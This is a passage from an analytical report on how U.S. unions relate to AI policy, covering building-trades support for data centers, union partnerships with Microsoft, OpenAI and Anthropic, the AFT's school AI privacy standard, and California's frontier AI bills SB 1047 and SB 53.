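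Labor has taken such deals before. West Coast dockworkers, for example, accepted generous retirement benefits in return for allowing container shipping. But unions also have reasons to refuse. When Mueller asked Shuler about President Trump's idea that AI companies should give equity to the federal government, she replied that his schemes of this kind "seem to never manifest". Retraining also has a poor reputation. In New Labor Forum's *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, the historian Jason Resnikoff describes a meatpacking union whose laid-off members went into job-training programs. The union's president later said the programs had left people "unemployed at a higher level of skill".

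The deepest reason to refuse is that the payments might stop once nobody needs human work, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay Woodhouse summarizes in *The Slow Way*, imagines a company replacing its staff with AI from the bottom up, ending with the chief executive. A union leader who believed this would not accept any sum of money, and would want to keep people necessary or stop AI from reaching that point.

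The AFL-CIO's Technology Institute leans this way when it insists that work is essential to human dignity, but money and workplace rules could meet most of labor's concrete demands so far. That could change if job losses became very large, because compensating a large part of the workforce would cost far more than compensating the workers at a few ports, and the AI companies would presumably resist the taxes needed to pay for it. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* also concludes that the industry's offers will not prevent a populist backlash.

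### Whether job loss would take over the campaign

Leicht also worries that safety would lose the competition for attention. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (2025), he argues that job loss tends to dominate any issue it touches. People notice when they or their friends lose work, they vote on it, and politicians are practiced at promising jobs. He points to the press conference for Stargate, a giant data center project, where executives promised transformative scientific advances but reporters kept asking about unemployment.

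He also doubts that a mass movement could keep up with the technology. If campaigners had rallied people around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a training threshold of 10^25 operations, he notes, the demand would already have been unworkable by 2025. A small group of experts can drop an outdated demand quickly, but a movement's members may see the change as a betrayal. Unions may be even slower, since delegates often set their policy at conventions held years apart.

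Organizers reply that the expert strategy has been failing anyway. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues, in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that Congress will act on AI one way or another and that the organized groups that show up will shape the law. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, says extinction is his main concern but that campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". According to Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun sees a real risk of misdirected energy but thinks broad politics and precise policymaking could coexist.

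Leicht agrees with the organizers more than his title suggests. He recommends groups with a narrow focus, such as labor or artists' copyright, that can support particular measures without merging into one movement. He also concedes that costly measures such as a slowdown won't pass without political support. The dispute is therefore largely about whether unions and safety groups should share a campaign or just help each other with particular bills. It also depends on whether fear of job loss makes people more or less willing to support catastrophic-risk rules, which researchers can test experimentally.

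### What a labor label could cost among Republicans

Safety advocates sought SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047. Leicht thinks such alliances make it harder to present safety as compatible with technological progress, and would put off people like David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser. In *AI & Jobs* (2025), he calls it "mistaken" to count on job losses to produce support for strong regulation. He says Republicans might resist job-based regulation because they were in power while AI spread and depend partly on technology donors. The office workers most exposed to AI also tend to be young, urban and Democratic, while data centers bring construction work to Republican states.

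Republicans have helped the safety movement on issues other than labor. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Senator Josh Hawley was among the first to demand the ban's removal, and that 17 Republican governors objected that it would take away their power to protect citizens. A campaign that looked like a union project might have had more trouble winning those votes.

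But Republican politics has changed since Leicht wrote. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that Trump's own supporters were asking whose jobs AI would take. Axios reported that Tom Leonard, a Republican running for governor of Michigan, called for a one-year moratorium on data centers and warned that AI would make it harder to find work. Alliances on AI can also be unusual. Garrison Lovely, whose book *Obsolete* is the subject of Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), points out that Elon Musk and the Service Employees union have been on the same side against Nancy Pelosi and the investor Marc Andreessen.

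Republicans may object to a labor label because of the unions, not the worry about jobs. A Republican can attack AI layoffs and still vote against the PRO Act, although the Teamsters have found some Republican allies on self-driving trucks. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), the organizer Stephen Lerner says Republicans suffered "massive defeats" in the midterms, so losing their support may now matter less. It still matters, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them until January 2029.

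### The labor case against talk of extinction

Before most of this, union officials made the opposite complaint, that existential risks were getting too much attention. In October 2023, days before the British government's AI Safety Summit, the TUC, Britain's main labor federation, helped organize an open letter to the prime minister. More than 100 organizations and experts signed, including the AFL-CIO and the main European and international federations. They objected that the summit was too focused on "remote 'existential risks'" from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that millions of people were already being harmed, for example by "being fired from your job by algorithm".

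This was partly a complaint about who was invited. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said working people had "yet to be given a seat at the table". Her colleague Mary Towers told the Royal Academy of Engineering that the risks of artificial general intelligence were "worthy of consideration and attention", so long as governments did not overlook immediate ones. The signatories also thought dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks. A safety campaign that invited unions and supported workplace rules could address most of these concerns.

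A harsher version treats warnings of extinction as advertising. On this view, the warnings suggest that a product that might end humanity must be very powerful, so investors should buy in and governments should consult the people who understand it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accept that some people who sign such warnings are sincere, but write that for others it is "a running of the con", as Religion News Service quotes them. In a later episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), they criticized Bernie Sanders, labor's best-known ally in the Senate, for hosting a panel on existential risk with Max Tegmark.

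Some labor scholars extend the charge to warnings about mass unemployment. Resnikoff argues that AI is less a technology than a story employers tell, in which machines make workers obsolete and nobody is to blame. He says employers in the 1950s used the word "automation" in much the same way while they sped up work and made jobs worse, and that unions suffered when they believed such claims. Josh Bivens, the Economic Policy Institute's chief economist, argues that blaming technology for unemployment and inequality diverts attention from policy failures, including the failure to check employers' power. The institute repeated the argument in May 2026.

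Matthew Scherer makes both charges against Senator Sanders in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, arguing that his warnings about jobs and extinction repeat the industry's own story and keep the debate on its terms. Scherer also found that Sanders's staff got their figure of nearly 100 million lost jobs by asking ChatGPT to judge which occupations AI could replace. That makes the figure too unreliable to base a campaign on.

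Scherer's case that AI can't replace many workers has weakened, however. He cites a 2025 study in which AI tools made programmers 19 percent slower, but coding tools have improved enormously since then. Jacobin's reviewer describes a software engineer whose colleagues now respond to any hard problem by asking why he doesn't "just give it to Claude", which then solves it in minutes. Some on the left also criticize the hype argument. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* accepts that there is plenty of hype but argues that dismissing fears of doom as advertising "falls woefully short" of explaining what is happening.

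The advertising theory also does not easily explain who is now making the warnings. A company may profit from sounding dangerous, but it would not profit from the ban on superintelligence in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose organizers excluded the industry. Even a warning that serves a company's interests may be true. Resnikoff and Bivens are more convincing when they argue that employers' power determines much of how AI affects workers, which could hold however capable the models become.

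Their argument still creates a problem for the alliance. The case for a common campaign depends on unions believing the companies' forecast that AI will soon do most work, and treating it as a threat. Union negotiators often have good reason to deny that forecast in public, because workers who expect to become obsolete soon may settle for less.

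## The view that AI growth serves union members: construction, data centers and pensions

Members of the building trades unions already have more work because of AI, while other unions argue over how many jobs it will destroy. Building trades workers pour the concrete, run the cables and fit the cooling systems for the data centers where AI companies train and run their models. Most of their leaders want the industry to keep growing, so anyone who asks organized labor to support limits on frontier AI has to take their position into account.

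### Who gets the work

Spending on data center construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, up 93.9 percent in a year, according to *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026). That is only about 5 percent of American construction spending, but much of the rest is shrinking. Total construction spending, including data centers, was 2.7 percent lower in September than a year earlier, according to the US Census Bureau. In July, nonresidential spending outside data centers and power generation fell to its lowest level since September 2023, according to *Data Centers Drive July Growth in US Nonresidential Construction Spending* (Contractor, 2026). Without data centers, many electricians and pipefitters would be competing for fewer jobs.

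Unlike teachers and nurses, construction workers also depend on their union for their next job. Todd Vachon, a labor scholar at Rutgers, told Bloomberg Law that members count on the union to connect them to work, and that without construction "they're basically on unemployment".

The boom is especially strong around Washington, D.C. Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) covers Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. Its political coordinator, Don Slaiman, estimated that data centers account for at least half of its members' working hours, according to Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*. The local has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. In a radio report carried by KTTZ (2026), one of them, a fourth-year apprentice named Herrera, said he makes $43 an hour and had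 just gone up to 60 hours a week. With overtime, that comes to more than $3,000 a week before tax. He was saving to buy a home for his family.

The power plants that supply data centers also bring work. Levy reports that a boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania was putting together a class of more than 200 apprentices after four years of recruiting none.

Some members are less enthusiastic than their leaders. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) draws on interviews with members of nine locals that build data centers. An electrician in California described working 58-hour weeks in such cramped conditions that people yelled at each other to move ladders. An apprentice in Ohio said her site had almost no fully qualified electricians to train people like her. Both used pseudonyms because union officers don't want members to criticize the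 projects in public. Labor Notes often sides with members against union officials, and these interviews aren't a representative sample, but they are a reason not to assume that the officers speak for everyone on the site.

Data center construction work is also temporary. A finished data center employs far fewer people than it took to build, so the building trades need the industry to keep growing and building new ones. If AI companies kept their existing data centers running but built no new ones, their software could go on replacing office workers while electricians ran out of data center work.

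### What the unions and OpenAI give each other

North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of 14 construction unions with more than 3 million members in the United States and Canada, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI agreed to support union careers and apprenticeships in building AI infrastructure. It also committed $1.5 million over five years to training and recruitment, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026). That is $300,000 a year, a trivial amount compared with the $2.5 billion a year that NABTU (2026) says its unions and contractors already spend on training. The unions joined the partnership to get construction work.

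OpenAI needs workers. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told Axios that reaching 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 would take 20 percent more tradespeople than exist today. OpenAI also gets political help. In their announcement, the partners list "policy development" and "project entitlement," the process of getting official permission to build, among the subjects they will work on together. Mike Monroe, NABTU's chief of staff, told Bloomberg Law that "it's helpful to have us in the room" when a company has to win over a community.

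The first project under this partnership is the Stargate campus in Saline Township, Michigan, which will serve OpenAI and Oracle. NABTU's *NORTH AMERICA’S BUILDING TRADES UNIONS ANNOUNCE DATA CENTER AGREEMENT* (2026) describes the deal, which was announced in April. All 14 unions will build the site under a national labor agreement, and the project should employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices. The developers get a trained workforce and presumably a promise not to strike, which is usual in such agreements. The president of Related Companies, whose affiliate is developing the campus, called Michigan's union workforce "a huge factor" in choosing the site.

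Neither announcement mentions any condition on the models OpenAI will train or run. The March text refers to "project safety", but that presumably means preventing accidents on building sites. The scarcity of skilled workers gave the unions bargaining power, and they used it to get jobs and labor standards, as construction unions normally would.

NABTU made further deals in 2026 with Microsoft, Meta and the investment firm BlackRock. The AFL-CIO and the teachers also have partnerships with AI developers, but these are mostly for training and don't make their members' next jobs depend on new data centers.

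### Lobbying against moratoriums

The building trades have worked hard to defend data centers. In Maine they opposed a statewide moratorium, which the governor vetoed. Levy reports that they also fought milder measures, including an Illinois proposal to make data centers supply their own energy and an attempt to end Virginia's sales tax exemption for the industry. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania who wants stricter rules, complained that unions "don't want to promote anything that would impede data center development".

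In May the IBEW urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction and for strong labor standards on the projects. In September, construction unions joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a new national coalition, the American Infrastructure Alliance (2026), which says it promotes "responsible" growth. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, describes its purpose more bluntly as fighting moratoriums.

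Unions that support data centers have lost many of the fights over them. New York's governor imposed the first statewide data center moratorium in July, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). By December, Labor Notes reports, five states had suspended approvals of new data centers, and voters had passed 45 of the 46 November ballot measures to restrict them.

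The unions did better in Congress. On December 1 the House gave final approval to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines and other energy projects. Little of the bill is about data centers, but Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, points out that power is the biggest obstacle to building them. The Laborers' union had urged the House to pass the bill, and the Boilermakers Union (2026) celebrated the result. Josh Hawley was one of only two Republican senators to vote against it, according to Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. Hawley had earlier helped defeat the federal ban on state AI laws, so on this bill the building trades opposed one of the safety movement's more useful Republicans.

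Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, defends working with the tech companies by arguing that refusing would achieve nothing. If his union backed a moratorium, he told Levy, "the data centers would still be getting built". The national spending figures support him, and contractors could often turn to nonunion workers. But his argument is hard to reconcile with Monroe's, because if union members at a council meeting help a project win approval, some projects would fail without them. McManus also spoke in May, before most of the state suspensions.

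### How other unions responded to the Sanders moratorium

Other unions are divided over the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to halt data center construction. Bloomberg Law found that only two of the roughly six union leaders who stood with Sanders in April explicitly supported a slowdown. National Nurses United and the American Association of University Professors, an AFT affiliate, have endorsed the bill. Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, says "we got to slow down", mainly because she worries about surveillance and job loss, but her union has not formally endorsed the bill.

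The AFT itself has not backed a moratorium on data centers. Weingarten explained that "we are deferring to the AFL-CIO within our big labor family." Very few of her members build data centers, so the building trades' interests seem to have influenced even a teachers' union. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the AFL-CIO in Massachusetts, opposes a moratorium for a different reason. She told Axios that she expects hospitals and universities to need data centers and thinks the country can build them responsibly. Nelson said the AFL-CIO's convention resolution fell short and wanted all the unions in one room to discuss how AI affects each of them.

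Two union officials debated data centers in newspapers. In the *New York Times* in August, Slaiman called them blue-collar workers' best chance in generations. He warned that if unions refuse them out of habit, the jobs will go to states where unions are weaker. He also said readers need data centers to keep streaming films, banking online and using chatbots. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), replied in the *Guardian* in September. According to Mills Rodrigo's summary, Turner argued that labor must unite against building data centers because of the technology they make possible.

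Turner's members are office workers, so each official was defending their own union's members. Slaiman treats data centers as general infrastructure, like power stations, while Turner treats them as part of the AI industry. Turner is closer to the truth about the current boom, since people were streaming films and banking online long before construction spending rose sharply.

Slaiman's warning about jobs moving to other states is stronger, but only against state and local bans. A company that can't build in Virginia may well build in Texas. Under a national moratorium, it would have to build abroad, which is harder, and the electricians would lose the work whether or not it did. Turner's call for unity would address competition between states, but it would require one group of workers to give up wages now to protect another group's jobs later. Neither a moratorium nor the OPEIU's position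 includes an obvious way to compensate the workers who would lose wages.

### Pensions

Union members also have a stake in AI through their retirement savings. Mills Rodrigo argues that much of their financial future depends on AI's success, whatever they think of the technology, because the soaring value of AI companies is holding up the stock market.

Suppose a $10 billion pension fund keeps half its money in American shares, and companies that depend on AI make up 40 percent of those shares by value. If a pause on AI training cut the value of these companies by a quarter, the fund would lose $500 million, or 5 percent. Members with individual retirement accounts would bear such a loss directly. Where a pension promises a fixed benefit, employers would usually have to pay more into the fund, which would leave less money for raises.

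A pension fund could also lose money if the AI industry grows too fast. On September 15, Weingarten wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs a council of federal regulators that watches for threats to the financial system. According to the AFT, she asked for an immediate investigation into the AI sector's "rapid debt-laden expansion" and the danger it posed to her members' retirement security. If companies are borrowing too much to build data centers, slower growth now might prevent a worse crash later, but a sudden pause could trigger a crash.

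Pensions probably matter less to the politics than construction jobs. The building trades' leaders talk about work and apprenticeships when they oppose moratoriums, and Weingarten called for a pause on dangerous frontier systems less than three months after her letter. Pension funds also have an unusually long horizon, because they have to pay people who will retire in 30 or 40 years, and they can't protect themselves from a catastrophe by buying different shares.

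### Whether safety rules would divide unions in the same way

A data center moratorium immediately takes work from particular union members, but a testing rule would not. If a new OpenAI model failed a safety test, the company would still need the Michigan campus to run its other models. The risk reports that SB 53 requires cost very little compared with a multibillion-dollar building project. In its memo on construction bans, the IBEW did not ask members to oppose rules for AI models. The building trades belong to a federation whose AI principles include testing and legal liability, though not specifically for catastrophic risks.

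They would therefore probably tolerate testing rules, even if they did little to support them. That might be enough, because safety campaigners can get help from teachers and nurses, and mainly need the electricians not to lobby against the rules.

The building trades' response to a liability bill is harder to predict. If a developer could owe billions of dollars in damages, lenders might become more cautious about financing its data centers, and the developer could warn its union partners that jobs were at risk. OpenAI's partnership with NABTU covers "policy development", so they already have a way to discuss such a bill. The fights in Illinois and Virginia are a bad sign, because they show that the building trades will oppose measures well short of a ban if these make data centers more expensive.

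But the unions accept some costs. The permitting bill they welcomed in December could make data centers pay about $35 billion more toward power transmission over ten years than under existing policy, according to an estimate Edwards cites from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor of the bill. The unions could accept that because the bill also makes it easier to build. They might accept liability on similar terms, particularly if developers could limit their exposure by carrying insurance and passing outside audits.

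A pause on training is much more likely to divide unions. A short pause might eliminate few construction jobs, because large projects take years and data centers also run existing models. But a long pause would remove a major reason to keep adding computing capacity, and the building trades depend on that construction.

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would stop data center construction until Congress passes an AI safety law, so it creates this conflict even for people who would accept such a law. Some safety campaigners will think that worthwhile. Limiting computing power is one of the few ways to slow frontier training directly, and data centers are unpopular enough for a moratorium to win votes that a technical testing bill might not. But for campaigners who mainly want testing or liability rules, tying those rules to a construction ban looks like a mistake, because it gives the building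 trades a strong reason to fight a law they might otherwise have ignored.

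## Do partnerships with AI developers weaken union criticism?

Construction unions already wanted data centers to be built before OpenAI gave them any money, so their support for the industry is little evidence of how a deal with an AI company affects a union. The AFL-CIO and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) are better cases because both have partnerships with AI developers and also campaign for AI regulation. Critics suspect that the partnerships weaken the campaigning.

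Co-optation means softening a critic's position by giving the critic money, status or a role in the thing it criticizes. A union can take a company's money and go on attacking it, so the money alone doesn't prove co-optation, though people often treat it as proof. A fairer test is whether, after the deal, the union drops demands, softens its language, or stays out of fights it would have joined. The union's earlier statements are a reasonable guide to the first two. The third requires a guess about what the union would have done without the deal, and the best basis for that guess is how similar unions without deals behaved.

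In October 2023, about six weeks before its deal with Microsoft, the AFL-CIO signed the open letter complaining that Britain's AI summit focused too much on existential risks, so its later silence on catastrophic risk can't be blamed on Microsoft.

### The AFL-CIO and Microsoft

Microsoft and the AFL-CIO announced their partnership in December 2023 with three goals (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft's experts would teach labor leaders and workers about AI. Workers would meet the company's developers at "labor summits" and help design "worker-centered technology". The two organizations would also lobby together, mainly for skills policies such as more apprenticeships and funding for technical education.

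Microsoft added a neutrality framework for future organizing by the federation's member unions. Under neutrality terms, an employer agrees not to campaign against a union its staff want to form. American employers often fight unionization hard, so the framework was probably worth more to the unions than the training. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, thought it was perhaps the broadest pledge of its kind by a major American company. *Microsoft and Labor Unions Form 'Historic' Alliance on AI* (Davalos and Eidelson, 2023) calls it a "template", so each union presumably still has to settle its own terms. An organizer for Hollywood's animators told People's World that the framework should help his union expand (*Early victory on the AI front*).

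Microsoft also gained from the pact, which GeekWire described as part of a public campaign to set the company apart from its rivals on AI and jobs.

There is little public evidence that the partnership has produced results. The announcement promised summits and workshops, but neither side seems to have published an example of a product that Microsoft changed on workers' advice. Much of the known organizing at Microsoft has been among video game workers, and the Communications Workers of America had already negotiated neutrality for workers at the company's Activision and ZeniMax studios. The partnership's clearest result may be the teachers' academy. When the academy opened, the AFT wrote in an email to supporters that Microsoft had already been working with the union through the AFL-CIO collaboration.

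The AFL-CIO has not dropped demands since 2023. Its 2025 program, which calls for legal liability, goes far beyond the training agenda it shares with Microsoft. The federation's language has also hardened. In 2023 AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler looked forward to "a new era of productive labor-management partnerships". By 2026 she was calling AI the biggest threat to working people, and the federation's leadership was accusing "Big Tech billionaires" of releasing untested technology.

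The federation could attack billionaires in general and still go easy on Microsoft, and the neutrality terms give it a reason to do so. It has also stayed out of the fight for a moratorium on data centers, which Microsoft builds. But its member construction unions want that work, and that alone is enough to explain its position.

### The teachers' AI academy

The AFT's deal involves more money and has drawn more criticism. In July 2025 the union and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), launched the National Academy for AI Instruction with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It offers free AI training to AFT members, starting with schoolteachers.

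The academy's five-year budget of $23 million comes entirely from Microsoft ($12.5 million), OpenAI ($10 million) and Anthropic ($500,000), according to the World Socialist Web Site. That is $4.6 million a year, or about $2.50 per AFT member. The union could easily survive without the money, but the academy would need a new funder. An AFT resolution commits the union to finding "sustainable funding and broad-based support" for the academy.

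According to the same resolution, educators will stay at the center of the academy's governance, with seats on its decision-making bodies. In May 2026 AFT president Randi Weingarten said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum, Education Week (2026) reported. Weingarten made the deal, so her statement is not independent evidence, but no one seems to have produced an example of interference. The companies can benefit without changing the lessons, because the academy aims to train 400,000 educators, many of whom will presumably learn on its funders' products and keep using them.

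### What the school standard requires

On September 7, 2026, Weingarten and Microsoft president Brad Smith signed the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), a contract of about 30 pages. Its main terms are:

- The company may not train AI models on data from students or educators, sell that data or use it for advertising. There is a narrow exception for safety and security, such as detecting a risk of self-harm.
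- It may not offer companion-style features designed to make students emotionally dependent.
- Features that take consequential actions for a student outside the company's own systems stay off unless the district turns them on.
- It must tell a school district about a suspected data breach within 72 hours.
- It must pay for an independent study of how well AI products work for different groups of students, with no say over the researchers or their findings.

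After removing identifying details, the company can still use data about how people use the tools to improve its products, but not to train generative models. Sparks (2026) points out in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that removing names may not be enough, because current AI models can often identify people from scattered details.

Outside auditors must certify Microsoft's security and privacy practices. Only one of the required certificates, ISO 42001, is specifically about managing AI, and Microsoft does not have it for its education products. The company aims to get it by the end of 2027, about eight months before the agreement expires.

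If the academy thinks Microsoft has broken the standard's terms, the two sides first discuss it in good faith, and Microsoft gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the academy or the AFT can strip the company of its status under the standard and announce this publicly, usually after giving it five business days to comment on the wording of the announcement. They can also go to court, immediately if there is serious continuing harm, but the standard sets no fines. A school district can end its contract over a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, and can seek damages, but only if it has put the standard's terms in that contract.

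That condition matters because Microsoft doesn't have to offer the terms to districts that don't ask for them. The standard also applies only to products designed mainly for education. The World Socialist Web Site concludes that it leaves out Microsoft 365, Copilot, Teams and Azure, which schools use every day. That looks right for the ordinary versions, but a classroom feature built into one of them might still be covered, because the clause excluding general-purpose products names none of the four and an addendum lists security certificates for Microsoft 365. The agreement lasts two years, and Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice, but the bans on selling student data and on training with it are permanent.

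Anthropic signed the pact on November 10. *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026), which relies on the union's announcement, reports that the terms automatically cover Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. This improves on making each district ask for the terms. The version that the National Academy for AI Instruction signed with Anthropic keeps the two-year term and still excludes general-purpose products.

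The standard is a privacy and child safety contract and should be judged as one. Despite its name, it has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and it does not require anyone to test the underlying models for dangerous capabilities. It also does not limit how many teachers a district may replace with software, which one would expect to be a union's main concern.

### Critics inside and outside the union

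Some objections come from members. Two UFT chapter leaders complained in the MORE Caucus' *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025) that the union had launched the academy with little input from ordinary members, though they did not oppose the idea. The AFT's California affiliate, the CFT (2025), put the word "partnerships" in quotation marks in a resolution its state council adopted in October 2025, and noted that Microsoft's money for the union was part of a $4 billion campaign to get its technology into schools.

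The newsletter essay *An Uncomfortable Union* objects to the funding itself. Its author supports teachers' unions but finds it "deeply problematic" that they take money from companies whose ultimate goal, in the author's view, is to replace teachers.

The harshest criticism comes from the World Socialist Web Site, which says that no teachers voted on the Microsoft standard and that its strictest bans, such as those on automated grading and discipline, apply to teachers and not to the company. The standard's text largely supports the second claim, since it has the academy instruct educators not to use AI in these ways and calls this a prohibition with "no exceptions". But the site ignores the limits on what Microsoft may do with data when it concludes that the union has agreed to police its members for Microsoft.

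The union's leaders reply that nobody else is protecting schools. The AFT says in its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) that it works with the companies out of "strategic necessity, not blind trust", because the federal government doesn't want its voice. Weingarten made a similar argument for the standard, saying that federal privacy laws "never envisioned the advent of AI" and that anything short of enforceable terms was "simply a wish list".

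Anthropic's record supports her view that binding terms are valuable. Sparks reports that the company pledged in July 2026 to follow the union's guidelines in Claude for Teachers and to align its protections with the federal student privacy law. In August it clarified that teachers who uploaded student work might still break that law unless their district had approved it. Fairplay, a child advocacy group, praised the unions for the Microsoft deal and condemned Congress for doing nothing, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026).

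It is harder to tell how much Microsoft gave up. Weingarten called the agreement "hard-fought", but Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* describes the commitments as principles the company "has long championed". Each has an obvious reason to describe it that way. Even if the company was already doing most of what the standard requires, a district is better off if it can sue over a broken promise.

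A private standard could also weaken the case for regulation by giving legislators an excuse to do nothing. So far the AFT has not treated the standard as a substitute for regulation. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that Weingarten hopes to see the safeguards "embedded in law".

### What the AFT did after taking the money

The AFT's demands have grown since the academy opened. In 2024, the union published principles for using technology in schools. In May 2026, ten months after the academy's launch, Weingarten called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools and on companion chatbots for children under 16. Convention delegates adopted that plan in July, according to Education Week's *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (2026). UFT president Michael Mulgrew, whose union co-founded the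 academy, still supported New York City's one-year ban on most student use of AI when he announced the Microsoft standard. The academy's funders would lose customers under these policies, so the unions' support for them is good evidence against co-optation.

The evidence on language is more mixed. Weingarten became much harsher about frontier AI, but her union, the AFT, oversold its partner's concessions. Its press release on the Microsoft deal called the agreement "iron-clad" and promised that "students can never be tracked", but the contract allows behavioral tracking if a district approves it in writing. The release explains that districts can add the protections to their own contracts, but it doesn't mention that the protections don't cover general-purpose products. The AFT would probably have pointed out that gap in someone else's deal. This is the best evidence the critics have, although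 union leaders also exaggerate what they have won from hostile employers.

On December 1, three weeks after the Anthropic agreement, Weingarten called for a pause on dangerous frontier systems. OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses are built on frontier models, and Microsoft depends heavily on them. Her call rules out the crudest version of the charge, that the money is enough to keep the union's president quiet about what its funders most want to do.

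Her call for a pause does not show that the money had no effect. Without the academy, she might have made it sooner or named particular companies. A funder can also accept a demand that governments restrain the whole industry more easily than a campaign to get its products out of classrooms, because the funder's rivals would have to stop too. And the call was her own position, which she could state without spending union money or sending lobbyists to Congress. An AFT campaign for a specific bill that its funders opposed would be stronger evidence.

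Unions without such deals offer a rough comparison. National Nurses United, which has no comparable partnership, backs the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data center bill. The American Association of University Professors also backs it, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026). The AFT does not back it, which Weingarten attributes to deference to the AFL-CIO. But the nurses also belong to the AFL-CIO, and the professors are affiliated with the AFT itself, so the AFT did not have to defer. A critic could reasonably suspect that the AFT was influenced by its negotiations with Microsoft over the school standard that summer.

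The suspicion is hard to confirm. The nurses' union endorsed Sanders in both of his presidential campaigns and would probably have supported his bill whatever the AFT did. The AFT's president has taken a position on frontier models at least as strict as the nurses'. The AFT and the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for a ban on superintelligence, during their partnerships with Microsoft. Unions that pay close attention to AI may be more likely both to make deals with developers and to sign declarations against them, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the money.

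OpenAI may provide a clearer test. It pays over 40 percent of the academy's budget, but it was still negotiating over the school standard in September and does not appear to have signed since. The standard's preamble says vendors who can't meet the requirements "are not eligible to serve the Academy". If OpenAI never signs, the union will have to stop using its products there or ignore its own rule for the sake of a $10 million funder.

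## Did union support matter to California's frontier AI safety bills?

California's legislature has twice passed a bill on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and unions supported both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. These bills carried penalties for companies, and lobbyists fought hard over them, whereas signing the Pro-Human AI Declaration committed nobody to anything. The legislature publishes lists of each bill's supporters and opponents, so readers can check what unions did as well as what their leaders said.

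### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to regulate AI models larger than any publicly known at the time. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some versions that other companies made by training those models further.

Many of the duties came early in a model's life, at the stage that layoff notices and retraining don't touch. Before training began, a developer would have needed a way to shut the model down, protection against theft, and a written safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could do "critical harm". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June version, lists what counted:

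- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that commits serious crimes on its own
- other harms of similar gravity

A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The final version added a yearly independent audit starting in 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). It also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

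The state attorney general would have enforced all this in court. Under the June version, the attorney general could seek damages for victims or an order to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation ($100 million for a model that cost $1 billion) and 30 percent for later ones.

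Wiener softened the bill before it passed. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges for false certifications. Some of the changes addressed complaints from Anthropic, which then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it.

The whistleblower section was the part most like labor law. It protected staff who went to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner with good grounds to think a developer was breaking the rules or its model was too dangerous. It also covered contractors and subcontractors, so someone hired through an outside firm to test a model could have used it.

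### How the actors' union tried to persuade Newsom

SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in September 2024, after both houses had passed the bill. According to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024), the union described the bill's safeguards against AI-enabled disasters such as bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure. It also gave a reason closer to its own work, writing that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" because its members had suffered from deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses.

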